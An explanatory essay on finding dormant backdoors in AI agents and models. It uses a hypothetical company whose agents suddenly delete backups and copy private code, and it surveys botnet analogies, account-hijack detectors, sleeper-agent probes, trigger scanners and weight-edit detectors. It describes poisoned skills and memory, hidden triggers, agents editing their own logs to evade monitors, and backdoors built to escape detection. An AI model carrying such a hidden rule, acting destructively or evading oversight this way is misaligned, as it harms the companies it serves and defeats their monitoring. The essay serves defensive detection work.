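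The public would almost certainly have heard about a destructive attack, such as one that wiped out hundreds of companies' backups on the same day. Investigators might still have blamed prompt injection or ordinary malware, especially if nobody had kept the agents' memory and model files. Even so, the lack of any such reports is fairly strong evidence that no one has carried out a large, openly destructive switch.

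*d* is much lower for a rule that has not yet been triggered. Public skills get the most attention, and researchers keep finding more malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven registries. Of the 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to run security checks. Outsiders cannot search a company's private agent memory in the same way, and a poisoned note could sit there for months without appearing in any registry.

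Weight backdoors are even harder to confirm. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models, and Matsuoka notes that even with open weights there may be no clean copy for comparison. An investigator who found a strange conditional behaviour would also have to show that someone had planted it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that released models are free of backdoors, though it gives no reason to suspect any particular model.

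Long dormancies have also had little time to end. Claude Code introduced skills only in October 2025, and OpenClaw appeared the following month, whereas botnets and dormant social media accounts have existed for much longer. A rule planted in early 2026 and set to wait a year would still be inactive.

The known incidents suggest that many attackers prefer to act at once. The attackers behind the two worms could already run programs through agents' settings, and they used that access to steal credentials. But attackers who act immediately are the easiest to catch. The malicious Nx packages lasted about four hours and the bad version of Nx Console lasted 39 minutes. The Amazon Q code, which did nothing, went unacknowledged for almost a week.

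## What do long-dormant bot accounts and botnets show?

Some bot accounts and botnets have stayed dormant for years. A bot account is a social media account that a program runs, and a botnet is a large set of bot accounts or infected computers under one controller. The examples here predate today's AI agents, so they are only an analogy. But they are real cases of people keeping large numbers of dormant bots in reserve, and they include two detectors that worked on a very large scale.

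### The Star Wars botnet

In early 2015, two researchers at University College London mapped where the English-speaking users in a random 1% sample of Twitter's users had posted from. The locations mostly matched where people live, but some formed two faint, sharp-cornered rectangles over North America and Europe that included uninhabited seas and deserts (Echeverria and Zhou, 2017, *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*).

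Many of the tweets from these empty places were fragments of Star Wars novels. Starting from these tweets, the researchers found 356,957 bots, all created between 20 June and 14 July 2013. None had posted more than 11 times, and the average was below seven. The bots then went silent but were still on Twitter in 2017.

Each account looked like a person who had tried Twitter and lost interest. It posted no links, mentioned nobody, and used sentences written by a human novelist. The bots were recognizable only as a group. Their program had attached a fake location to half of their tweets, probably to make them look more real, and had picked the locations evenly from two rectangles on the map. Of the 1.2 million tweets with a location, only 38 fell outside the rectangles. Only 3.4% of users in the random sample had ever shared a location, compared with 97.7% of the bots.

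Echeverria and Zhou worried that the owner could reactivate the botnet at any time to send spam, fake a trend or imitate public opinion. They did not report that this had happened, but the bots may not have been entirely idle, since an account can follow people or click on advertisements without posting. Several users outside the botnet each had more than 10,000 followers from it, so the owner had probably sold some of the bots as fake followers.

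### Bots held in reserve

Better evidence of bots becoming active after a long dormancy comes from Turkey. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, identified 212,916 bots that pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics. A group of bots would post a slogan surrounded by random words within about a minute, then delete the posts. Twitter's ranking did not account for the deletions, so the slogan could still trend.

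Of the bots still on Twitter, 65% joined their first recorded attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% did so within three months. They also tended to start in waves. Of the surviving bots created in 2020, 84% began work in 2021 or later, with peaks in February 2021, November 2021 and June 2022. Many older bots stopped working around the last two dates, so the new ones look like replacements for bots that Twitter had removed or blocked. The February 2021 peak fits less well, because Elmas didn't find many bots stopping around then. Elmas's explanation is that the operators kept spare accounts as "sleeping agents", or bought them from a supplier who did.

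The 65% probably overstates how many bots were deliberately waiting. It comes from a 1% sample of tweets, which would often miss a bot's first attack and record a later one. Some of the accounts may also have been stolen, and a five-year-old account that is stolen and used the next day has not been dormant for five years. In earlier work, Elmas and other researchers gave a test account's password to a phishing site that the fake trends advertised, and the account took part in 563 attacks over six months.

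*Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022), a study of paid retweets, examined 5,332 suspended bots, of which 3,750 were created within four days in October 2013. Most of the group became active only in 2015, which looks like a reserve. Another 862 accounts, which Twitter had not suspended, were mostly several years old when they began retweeting heavily in March 2017. Of their users, 33 complained of being hacked, so these had probably been ordinary people's accounts until then.

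The researchers concluded that a detector should determine when an account is a bot as well as whether it is one. The same applies to agents. If one of Marlow's agents saved a poisoned note in March, its work in January is not evidence of how hard the rule is to detect.

### Accounts that woke up or changed purpose

Some accounts are closer to retasking because they keep their followers but take on a new identity. One account posted Islamic quotations and promised to follow back anyone who followed it. It was later renamed to look like an official Qatari source and, with 90,000 followers, spread a false rumour of a coup in Qatar.

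Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) estimated in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* that 106,548 popular accounts had been repurposed. The figure comes from a classifier, and they advise having an expert check its results. They found that long silences before the change were more common among repurposed accounts that Twitter had linked to state campaigns, but did not see this pattern among popular accounts. Many of the popular accounts apparently stayed active until they changed, and their normal activity built up the trust that someone later exploited. This makes them a closer match for a dormant agent than the Star Wars bots are.

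A large group of dormant accounts can also become active again for innocent reasons. In *Investigating Coordinated 'Social' Targeting of High-Profile Twitter Accounts*, Heidenreich, Mujib and Williams (2020) found about 2 million accounts created before 2010 among the recent followers of prominent users. They checked the posting histories of some of these accounts and found that many had resumed posting in early 2020 after a year or more of silence, with a peak on 21–23 March.

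This could have been a botnet switching on, or people returning to old Twitter accounts because lockdowns were beginning in the United States and many suddenly had more free time. The researchers did not settle on a cause.

### Why are old accounts worth money?

Platforms and their users are more suspicious of new accounts than of old ones. Twitter, for example, may have filtered out posts from new accounts, which would make a new bot less useful. Echeverria and Zhou note that aged bots sell for more than new ones on the black market, and Heidenreich and colleagues mention sellers who hold accounts for up to a year before selling them.

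A long dormancy doesn't require a long-term plan. A seller can create thousands of accounts cheaply, leave them unused, and later sell them to a customer whose purpose did not exist when the seller made them. Different people can prepare the accounts, buy them and benefit from them.

A bot account can gain value from age alone, even without the added access that a dormant agent may gain while it waits. Similarly, a skill with a long clean record might attract more users. None of the agent incidents described earlier is known to have involved someone selling dormant agents, but the bot market shows how such a trade could work.

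### Conficker, a botnet waiting for orders

The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. The infected machines regularly checked a changing list of internet domains, and the worm's author could send them instructions by registering one. Security researchers learned from the worm's code that a new version would start checking many more domains on 1 April 2009, and some people predicted an internet meltdown.

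The defenders tried to stop the instructions from arriving. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, asked the operators of the affected top-level domains (endings such as .com and the national codes) to register or block the addresses first. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), all 110 agreed to cooperate, and the day passed with little visible change. Prince's *Conficker* (2010) reports that the infected machines received a small update, briefly took part in attempts to sell fake antivirus software, and then went silent for months. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure called Conficker a "headless botnet".

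The update and the scams show that the worm's author could still reach some machines. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* notes that the worm had begun to use direct connections between infected computers before 1 April, so domains were no longer the only way to reach them. One variant removed itself in May but left the network of direct connections in place.

The Conficker Working Group, the companies and researchers that fought the worm, reviewed the effort in *Lessons Learned* (2011). iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that, in the group's view, its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. In Matsuoka's terms, the defenders had largely blocked the trigger but left the implant in place.

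They could do this because the rule was in code they could analyse. The code revealed a date and the addresses to block, which a backdoor in a model's weights would not.

### How COMPA compared an account with its own past

*COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) presents a detector for hijacked accounts, based on the idea that an account usually behaves differently after it is stolen. Many owners also change their habits, so the detector looks for several accounts that change in the same way at about the same time.

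COMPA first builds a profile of each account with at least 10 past messages. The profile covers up to seven features:

- the hour of posting
- the application that sent the message
- the language
- the topic
- the websites it links to
- the people it addresses
- whether those people belong to the same local network

It then gives a new message a score for each feature, from 0 for normal to 1 for highly unusual. Suppose a user has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. Another English message scores 0 because English is above that average. A Russian one scores 1 because the user has never written in Russian. German is below the average, so a German message scores 1 minus its share of past messages:

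$$
1 - \frac{9}{21} \approx 0.57
$$

COMPA adds up the scores, giving more weight to features that better separated hijacked from normal messages in a set of labelled examples. On Twitter, the sending application had by far the largest weight. This makes sense because Twitter itself adds the application's name to the message, so an attacker can't easily fake it. If the total exceeds a threshold, the message violates the profile.

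The system also groups messages from the same hour that share four consecutive words or a similar link. It treats a group of *n* messages as suspicious if the share that violate their senders' profiles is greater than

$$
\max(0.1,\; 0.82 - 0.005n)
$$

COMPA requires stronger evidence for small groups of similar messages because these often arise by coincidence. In a group of 10, more than 77% of the messages must be unusual, compared with more than 32% in a group of 100. For groups of 144 or more, 10% is enough. COMPA also makes an exception for popular applications that post nearly identical messages for many users, such as a running app that announces its users' workouts.

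Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on about 10% of public tweets for three months in 2011. When it grouped messages by text, it flagged 343,229 accounts as hijacked, of which the researchers could not confirm 12,382 (3.6%). This percentage is a share of the flagged accounts, whereas a false-positive rate would be a share of the clean ones.

The groups matter because they reduce false alarms. In a separate test, the researchers checked 64,368 randomly chosen messages against their senders' profiles without using the groups. About 4% violated the profile, and a manual review found no sign of hijacking in them. At that rate, the 15 million tweets in their daily stream would have produced around 600,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

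COMPA cannot flag a single hijacked account, because it needs a group of similar messages. In July 2011, someone took over a Fox News account and falsely reported that President Obama had been assassinated. There were too few similar messages to form a group, although a direct comparison with the account's history showed large differences in everything except language. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) addresses high-profile accounts like this one, which often behave consistently enough for a detector to check them individually.

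COMPA also can't detect an attack until the attack has spread. In a simulated worm outbreak on Twitter, COMPA detected the worm after 20 minutes, when it had reached 2,256 accounts.

### How SynchroTrap found accounts acting together

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's SynchroTrap, which was designed to find accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time. It does not require information about how an account behaved in the past.

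The system records each action as a user, a time and a shared object, such as the page a user likes or the internet address a user logs in from. Actions by two users match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for example within an hour. Over a period such as a week, the similarity of users *i* and *j* is the number of matched actions divided by the total, counting each matched pair once:

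$$
\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}
$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the set of actions by user *i*. If two accounts each like 10 pages and 8 of the likes match, their similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. With only one match it is 1/19, or about 0.05. SynchroTrap links every pair above a chosen threshold, and each set of accounts connected by these links becomes a cluster. Facebook ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because almost every account in the larger ones turned out to be malicious.

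In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples from each of the five kinds of activity it covered and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each were malicious. Cao and colleagues could compare the results with Facebook's other detectors for three of the five kinds, and those detectors had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. They did not measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

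SynchroTrap is also slow by design, because it detects behaviour that stays synchronized over days. The weekly analysis alone took about 15 hours on 200 machines. A short burst of activity might not produce enough matches, so Facebook relied on other systems to catch abrupt changes. At Marlow, where agents switched and began deleting backups on the same day, SynchroTrap would probably have helped more with investigating the attack than with stopping it. Facebook's cut-off would also have excluded a cluster of 110 agents.

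### What carries over to AI agents?

An idle account attracts attention when it suddenly starts posting. A dormant agent does useful work the whole time, which makes it harder to suspect before the switch but also leaves a much better baseline of its normal behavior. Most of the Star Wars bots probably posted too little for COMPA to build a profile, whereas Marlow has a record of about 650,000 tasks.

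COMPA's comparison with past behaviour therefore carries over fairly well to agents. A monitor could compare the tools an agent uses and the outside addresses it contacts, instead of the sending application and linked websites. False alarms would still be a problem. If 4% of Marlow's 5,000 daily tasks looked unusual, its staff would have to examine 200 alarms a day. An agent with one narrow job may be easier to monitor individually, as a news organisation's account is.

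The record of what agents do also has to be complete. Many of the Turkish bots looked abandoned because they deleted their attack posts. For 87% of them, the last post still visible was at least a month older than their last known attack. Researchers could see the attacks only in data collected before the deletions. An agent that can edit its own logs could falsely appear inactive in the same way, so the harness should store its records where the agent can't change them.

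Synchronized behaviour is harder to interpret in agents than in bot accounts. Cao and colleagues think malicious accounts act together partly because their owner has a limited number of machines and customers' deadlines to meet. Agents with the same implant may share only a model. They can belong to hundreds of companies that run them on their own machines and don't compare logs. If ordinary words trigger the implant, the agents may also switch objectives on different days.

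Clean agents often behave alike because they share a model and a harness. If all of Marlow's build agents run the same tests at 2 a.m., SynchroTrap could put them in one large cluster on a normal night. Statistics pooled across a fleet need to allow for this. A more useful warning sign, which COMPA looks for, is many agents departing from their own usual behavior in the same way, though a routine update can also cause this.

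Twitter repeatedly removed the Turkish bots that were attacking, and the operators replaced them with others that had not yet drawn attention. Similarly, if Marlow shut down only the 110 agents that switched, the other 90 could still have the same rule.

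## Can a hidden rule be found before it is triggered?

To clear the 90 agents that didn't switch, Marlow's staff would need to find a rule that has not yet done anything. Testing can catch a model that misbehaves openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained those saboteurs to conceal anything. To expose a dormant rule through testing, the tester would have to find the trigger.

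The alternative is to look inside the model. Its weights stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a particular text. Both kinds of inspection need the model's files, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the developer to do them. The main methods need different things and give different kinds of answer:

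| Method | Needed besides the model's files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The live input | A warning that this input will set off the rule |
| Memorization scan | A few ordinary questions | Candidate triggers and a verdict on the model |
| Activation matching | A clean model and a broad set of prompts | A ranking of topics that the model processes unusually |
| Feature comparison | The original model and, so far, examples of the trigger | An internal feature linked to the rule |
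| Weight inspection | Examples of edited and clean models | A verdict on the model |

### Probes on a model's activations

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic tried to predict when the models from its Sleeper Agents experiment would write insecure code. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" filled in and once with "yes". They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave them a direction, called a linear probe. With *h*(*x*) for the activations of a middle layer at the end of text *x*, a new prompt gets the score:

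$$
\text{score}(x) = \bigl(h(\text{question, "no"}) - h(\text{question, "yes"})\bigr) \cdot h(x)
$$

A high score means the activations lean towards the "no" answer. The researchers used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to make the probe, yet it separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so a useless probe gets 50%. The score depends only on the prompt, so a harness could stop the request before the model writes anything.

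As expected, the same method found no separation in a model without a backdoor. More surprisingly, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor had apparently changed the activations so much that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it, and Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

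*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that a probe can show that a model's activations contain some information but not that the model uses it. This matters little for an alarm, which only has to be accurate. A more serious problem is that a probe for bad behaviour in general could miss a backdoor. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the direction associated with a backdoor often differs from the direction associated with the behaviour it produces.

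A probe also detects a backdoor only when it is triggered, so the scores at Marlow would have stayed low from February to July whether or not the model had one. A high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms either. With an AUROC of 99.3%, 0.7% of clean prompts could still score higher than every triggered one. In that case, any threshold low enough to catch a triggered prompt would give Marlow at least 35 false alarms a day from 5,000 tasks, even with only one check per task.

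### Searching for the trigger

Language models memorize some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. Their scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, uses this to search for a trigger that nobody has told it about:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model often fills the gap with text close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
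2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions. A likely trigger is one that the model processes almost separately from the question, that makes the output more predictable, and that moves the output away from the normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

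The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these models themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner's search for candidates assumed nothing about the hidden behaviour, but for insecure code its last step counted security flaws in the output, so someone had to know to look for those flaws.

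Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed reply. A rule without a trigger phrase is even harder to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a released trigger scanner on 18 models whose biased output was triggered by a type of task instead of a phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content. Their median score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. An edit like Lazarus might also escape a search for memorized examples, because it involves no training on poisoned text.

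Hughes and colleagues tested whether a defender who already knows which behaviour to fear can find the trigger with access to the model's weights but not its training data. They tried three methods that adjusted an input step by step until the model misbehaved, and none found the planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are texts that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

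A plain look-up did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that a defender could recognize a trigger they had tried. It doesn't show that a defender would think to try it. The approach also quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers, since a trigger made of two tokens from the same list would mean trying about 576 million pairs.

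A high-scoring token may be a jailbreak rather than the trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the feared behaviour, so the trigger's top rank was not useful evidence. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false positives by also measuring how each token changed the link between the input and the weights involved in the behaviour. They concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak still deserves suspicion.

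Triggers defined by their meaning, such as a date, have been hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the circumstances that produce it. This worked in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

### Mapping the neighbourhood of a trigger

A defender may not need the trigger itself if its general subject can be found. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trained copy learns the suspect's normal processing without its hidden rule. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences over all layers *l*:

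$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \bigl\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \bigr\rVert
$$

A version that compares only the direction of the activations, and ignores their size, usually worked better.

One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74 above. Neither group met the trigger condition, but an auditor who read both would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

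Hughes and colleagues saw a similar spillover in a model whose trigger was any phrase referring to one American president. The names of two other presidents also triggered it, in up to 97% of trials.

Across eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. These scores matter little to an auditor, who doesn't have the trigger. The neighbouring groups mostly scored between about 3 and 8. The output also only ranks the groups, so it doesn't establish whether a model is backdoored. Even a clean model has a top 5%, which is about 26 of the 518 groups.

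The method is of little use when the trigger is a random string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The prompts were also ordinary chat requests, so Marlow would need to add prompts in the format of its own harness to have much chance of finding a rule that depends on a particular tool.

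I find the results for two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the most informative because these were the only suspect models in which no researcher had installed the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship of politically sensitive topics. The relevant group scored 5.01 standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 for DeepSeek, and they say the comparison can't establish whether anyone intended the behaviour. The method may therefore work less well on conditional behaviour that researchers did not install than on backdoors made for a test.

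### Comparing a model with its original

When a suspect model is a modified version of a known one, the defender can study what changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) ran both versions on the same text and subtracted one's activations from the other's. Kumar then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, to look for a feature that corresponded to the backdoor. The test used one model with 360 million parameters, trained to write insecure database queries when the text gave a particular year.

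The best feature was active only on text with the trigger, so it had no false positives, but it covered just 25% of the triggered samples. That low figure comes from the set-up. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, which was 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples had the trigger, no feature could have covered more than

$$
\frac{125}{500} = 25\%
$$

The bigger problem is that Kumar picked the best of at least 3,840 features by using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. An auditor with those labels would already know the trigger. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can leave a clean trace in the difference between two models, but an auditor would still need a way to recognize that trace among thousands of harmless changes.

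### The Lazarus detector

Zeng and colleagues looked for traces of their own Lazarus edits in the weights, first using two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each examined 114 edited and 103 clean model files, one at a time, with a limit of two hours per file and no original for comparison.

Astra identified 83 of the edited files and wrongly flagged one clean file as edited, but it gave no verdict on any of the other clean files. Opus 5.5 identified 64 edited files and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It called files clean much more often than Astra did, correctly for 96 files and wrongly for 47.

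The researchers then turned this kind of inspection into a fixed detector that combines five measurements of the weights in the model's last block. Two of them, taken from the AI inspections, pick out neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer. The other three check for patterns that the researchers knew their editing method would leave. They trained the detector on 151 of the files and tested it on the remaining 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited files (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

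The two measurements from the AI inspections alone caught the same share of edited files as all five together, but wrongly flagged far more of the clean ones (32.3%). The lower false-positive rate therefore depends on knowing how the attacker makes the edit. All the edited files were also variants of three models, so the ones in the test closely resembled the ones in training. The detector might do considerably worse on another kind of edit, which Zeng and colleagues have not tested. The false-positive rate of 3 out of 31 is also a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

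### How much is a flag worth?

Suppose a public hub holds 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 has an edit of this kind. The proportion is invented, as nobody knows the real one. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models, along with some 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is really edited would be:

$$
P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%
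$$

More than 99% of the flags would be wrong. A flag still makes an edit about nine times as likely, so it justifies looking further but not accusing a publisher. A model that passes has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of carrying such an edit, but passing is little evidence against other kinds of backdoor.

Investigators could then run a different check on only the flagged models. If Astra's errors were independent of the detector's, a model flagged by both would have about a 41% chance of being edited. I expect the real figure to be lower, because both checks respond to unusual neurons and may wrongly flag the same clean models. Astra's error rate is also uncertain, because it is based on just one false accusation in 103.

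Comparing the model with the original is better when the original is available. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas their edit changes a few weights a lot. If Marlow's copy is supposed to be identical to the developer's, its staff can compare the two files' digital fingerprints. A match rules out tampering after the developer published the file, but not a backdoor that was already in it.

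### Could a backdoor be impossible to detect?

The methods above depend on side effects, such as memorized examples or oddly sized weights, so an attacker who knows a method can try to avoid the side effect it detects. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every practical detector, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

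"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model gives the answer the company wants.

One of the proofs applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the bank can query but not look inside. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the honest one, and cryptographers believe that would take an impossible amount of computation. Someone without the key also can't make new altered applications,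 even after seeing some.

A stronger proof covers the case where the bank has the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. The bank then can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one unless it can solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are infeasible. But this proof applies only to two simple kinds of model, those based on a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks and language models, but it needs stronger assumptions and an extra step to make the finished model unreadable.

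Researchers don't yet know whether someone could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model whose weights a defender can read. The theorem shows that querying a model, however many times, can't in general guarantee that it has no backdoor. It doesn't suggest that existing backdoors are undetectable, and the scanners found most of the ones they were designed for.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could demand proof that the training was honest, including the choice of random numbers, but this is expensive and works only if both sides have agreed on the procedure. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret alteration that triggers the backdoor, provided the defender knows roughly how large the alteration is. Limiting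 an agent's permissions is another defense that doesn't require finding the backdoor.

### Rules outside the weights

If the rule at Marlow is in the shared memory or the release skill, none of the weight scans will find it. The model's files would match the developer's exactly, so a clean scan would be correct. Activation matching would also miss the rule unless the staff loaded the poisoned note along with the test prompts.

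Monitoring activations may still help while an agent is reading hostile text. Pulipaka and colleagues examined models' internals as they processed documents designed to plant a false memory. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the output, and the attack was more likely to succeed when more attention went to the hostile passage. A few well-chosen components carried much of this signal, so a monitor could need little compute, and probes trained on one model worked to some extent on others. Matsuoka cautions that a rule added after release may not produce the same internal pattern as a backdoor in the weights, so a probe developed for sleeper agents can't be assumed to detect it.

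Stored text is easier to inspect than weights but changes much more often. A scan of the weights stays valid until someone replaces the file, whereas Marlow's agents can write to their shared memory during any of their 5,000 daily tasks.

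## How can a sudden change in one agent or model be measured?

If inspection doesn't find the rule, Marlow's staff have to recognize the switch from its effects. They first need to consider what could have changed, because a method that detects one kind of change can miss another completely:

| Change | What differs afterwards | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model, the prompt or an extension | Often the answers to ordinary questions | Fixed test questions, or a comparison of files |
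| An unchanged model meets its trigger | Only what the agent does while the trigger condition holds | Records of live actions |
| Someone seeds the memory | The stored notes, and any actions that depend on them | A comparison with an earlier copy of the memory |

Fixed test questions are a small set sent repeatedly, so that a lasting change in the answers points to a change in the system. They are almost useless for detecting a triggered change, because a question without the trigger leaves *T* at 0. Staff who sent test questions every hour that Tuesday would have seen the usual answers while the agents copied private code. Those answers would still have suggested that the model was unlikely to have been swapped.

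Questions sent straight to the model test only the model and the software that serves it. To check the standing prompt and the release skill, Marlow would have to send the questions through the agent's harness or compare those files with approved copies.

### Checking a rented model from outside

A company that rents access to a model over the internet has no model file to compare, and the model's name is a poor substitute. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a label that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. They sent identical requests under six model names for two months and collected 69,600 labels. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different labels, even when it included a fixed release date. An alarm for every new label would go off frequently, and OpenAI now describes the label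 as deprecated.

A more direct approach is to measure the model's output. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore averaged several readings from each period and compared the averages:

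$$
S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\bigr|
$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens for which the provider returned a value, and *ā<sub>i</sub>* is the average log probability of token *i*. If the averages for three tokens move by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, *S* is 0.2. To test whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the readings between the two periods many times and recalculated *S* each time.

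Hourly checks with the newest method cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. It was also the most sensitive. On 290 altered versions of five small models, its AUROC was 91.5%, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did less well on LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changed the models far less. None of the alterations resembled a Lazarus edit to a few neurons, so the test provides no evidence that the method would detect one.

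Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They had no list of real changes to check against, so they set a very strict alarm rule. The difference between one day's readings and the next had to be large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

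The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The results are good evidence that the output of rented models shifts without notice, but they don't show how many of the shifts came from new weights rather than other possible causes, such as a new prompt or different hardware.

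Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called B3IT that needs only the model's reply. It works at the lowest temperature, the setting at which a model picks its most probable next token with as little randomness as possible. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but for a few, called border inputs, two or more tokens are practically tied as the most probable, and the reply varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model always returns the same token.

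Finding border inputs is surprisingly easy. B3IT tries short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If each prompt is an even tie between two tokens, three answers will agree by luck a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts in an unchanged model is:

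$$
\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.1\%
$$

Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Its AUROC was 90% across a range of changes and 87% for a single step of fine-tuning. The best earlier method that used only replies reached 88% across the same range and would cost $67 a year.

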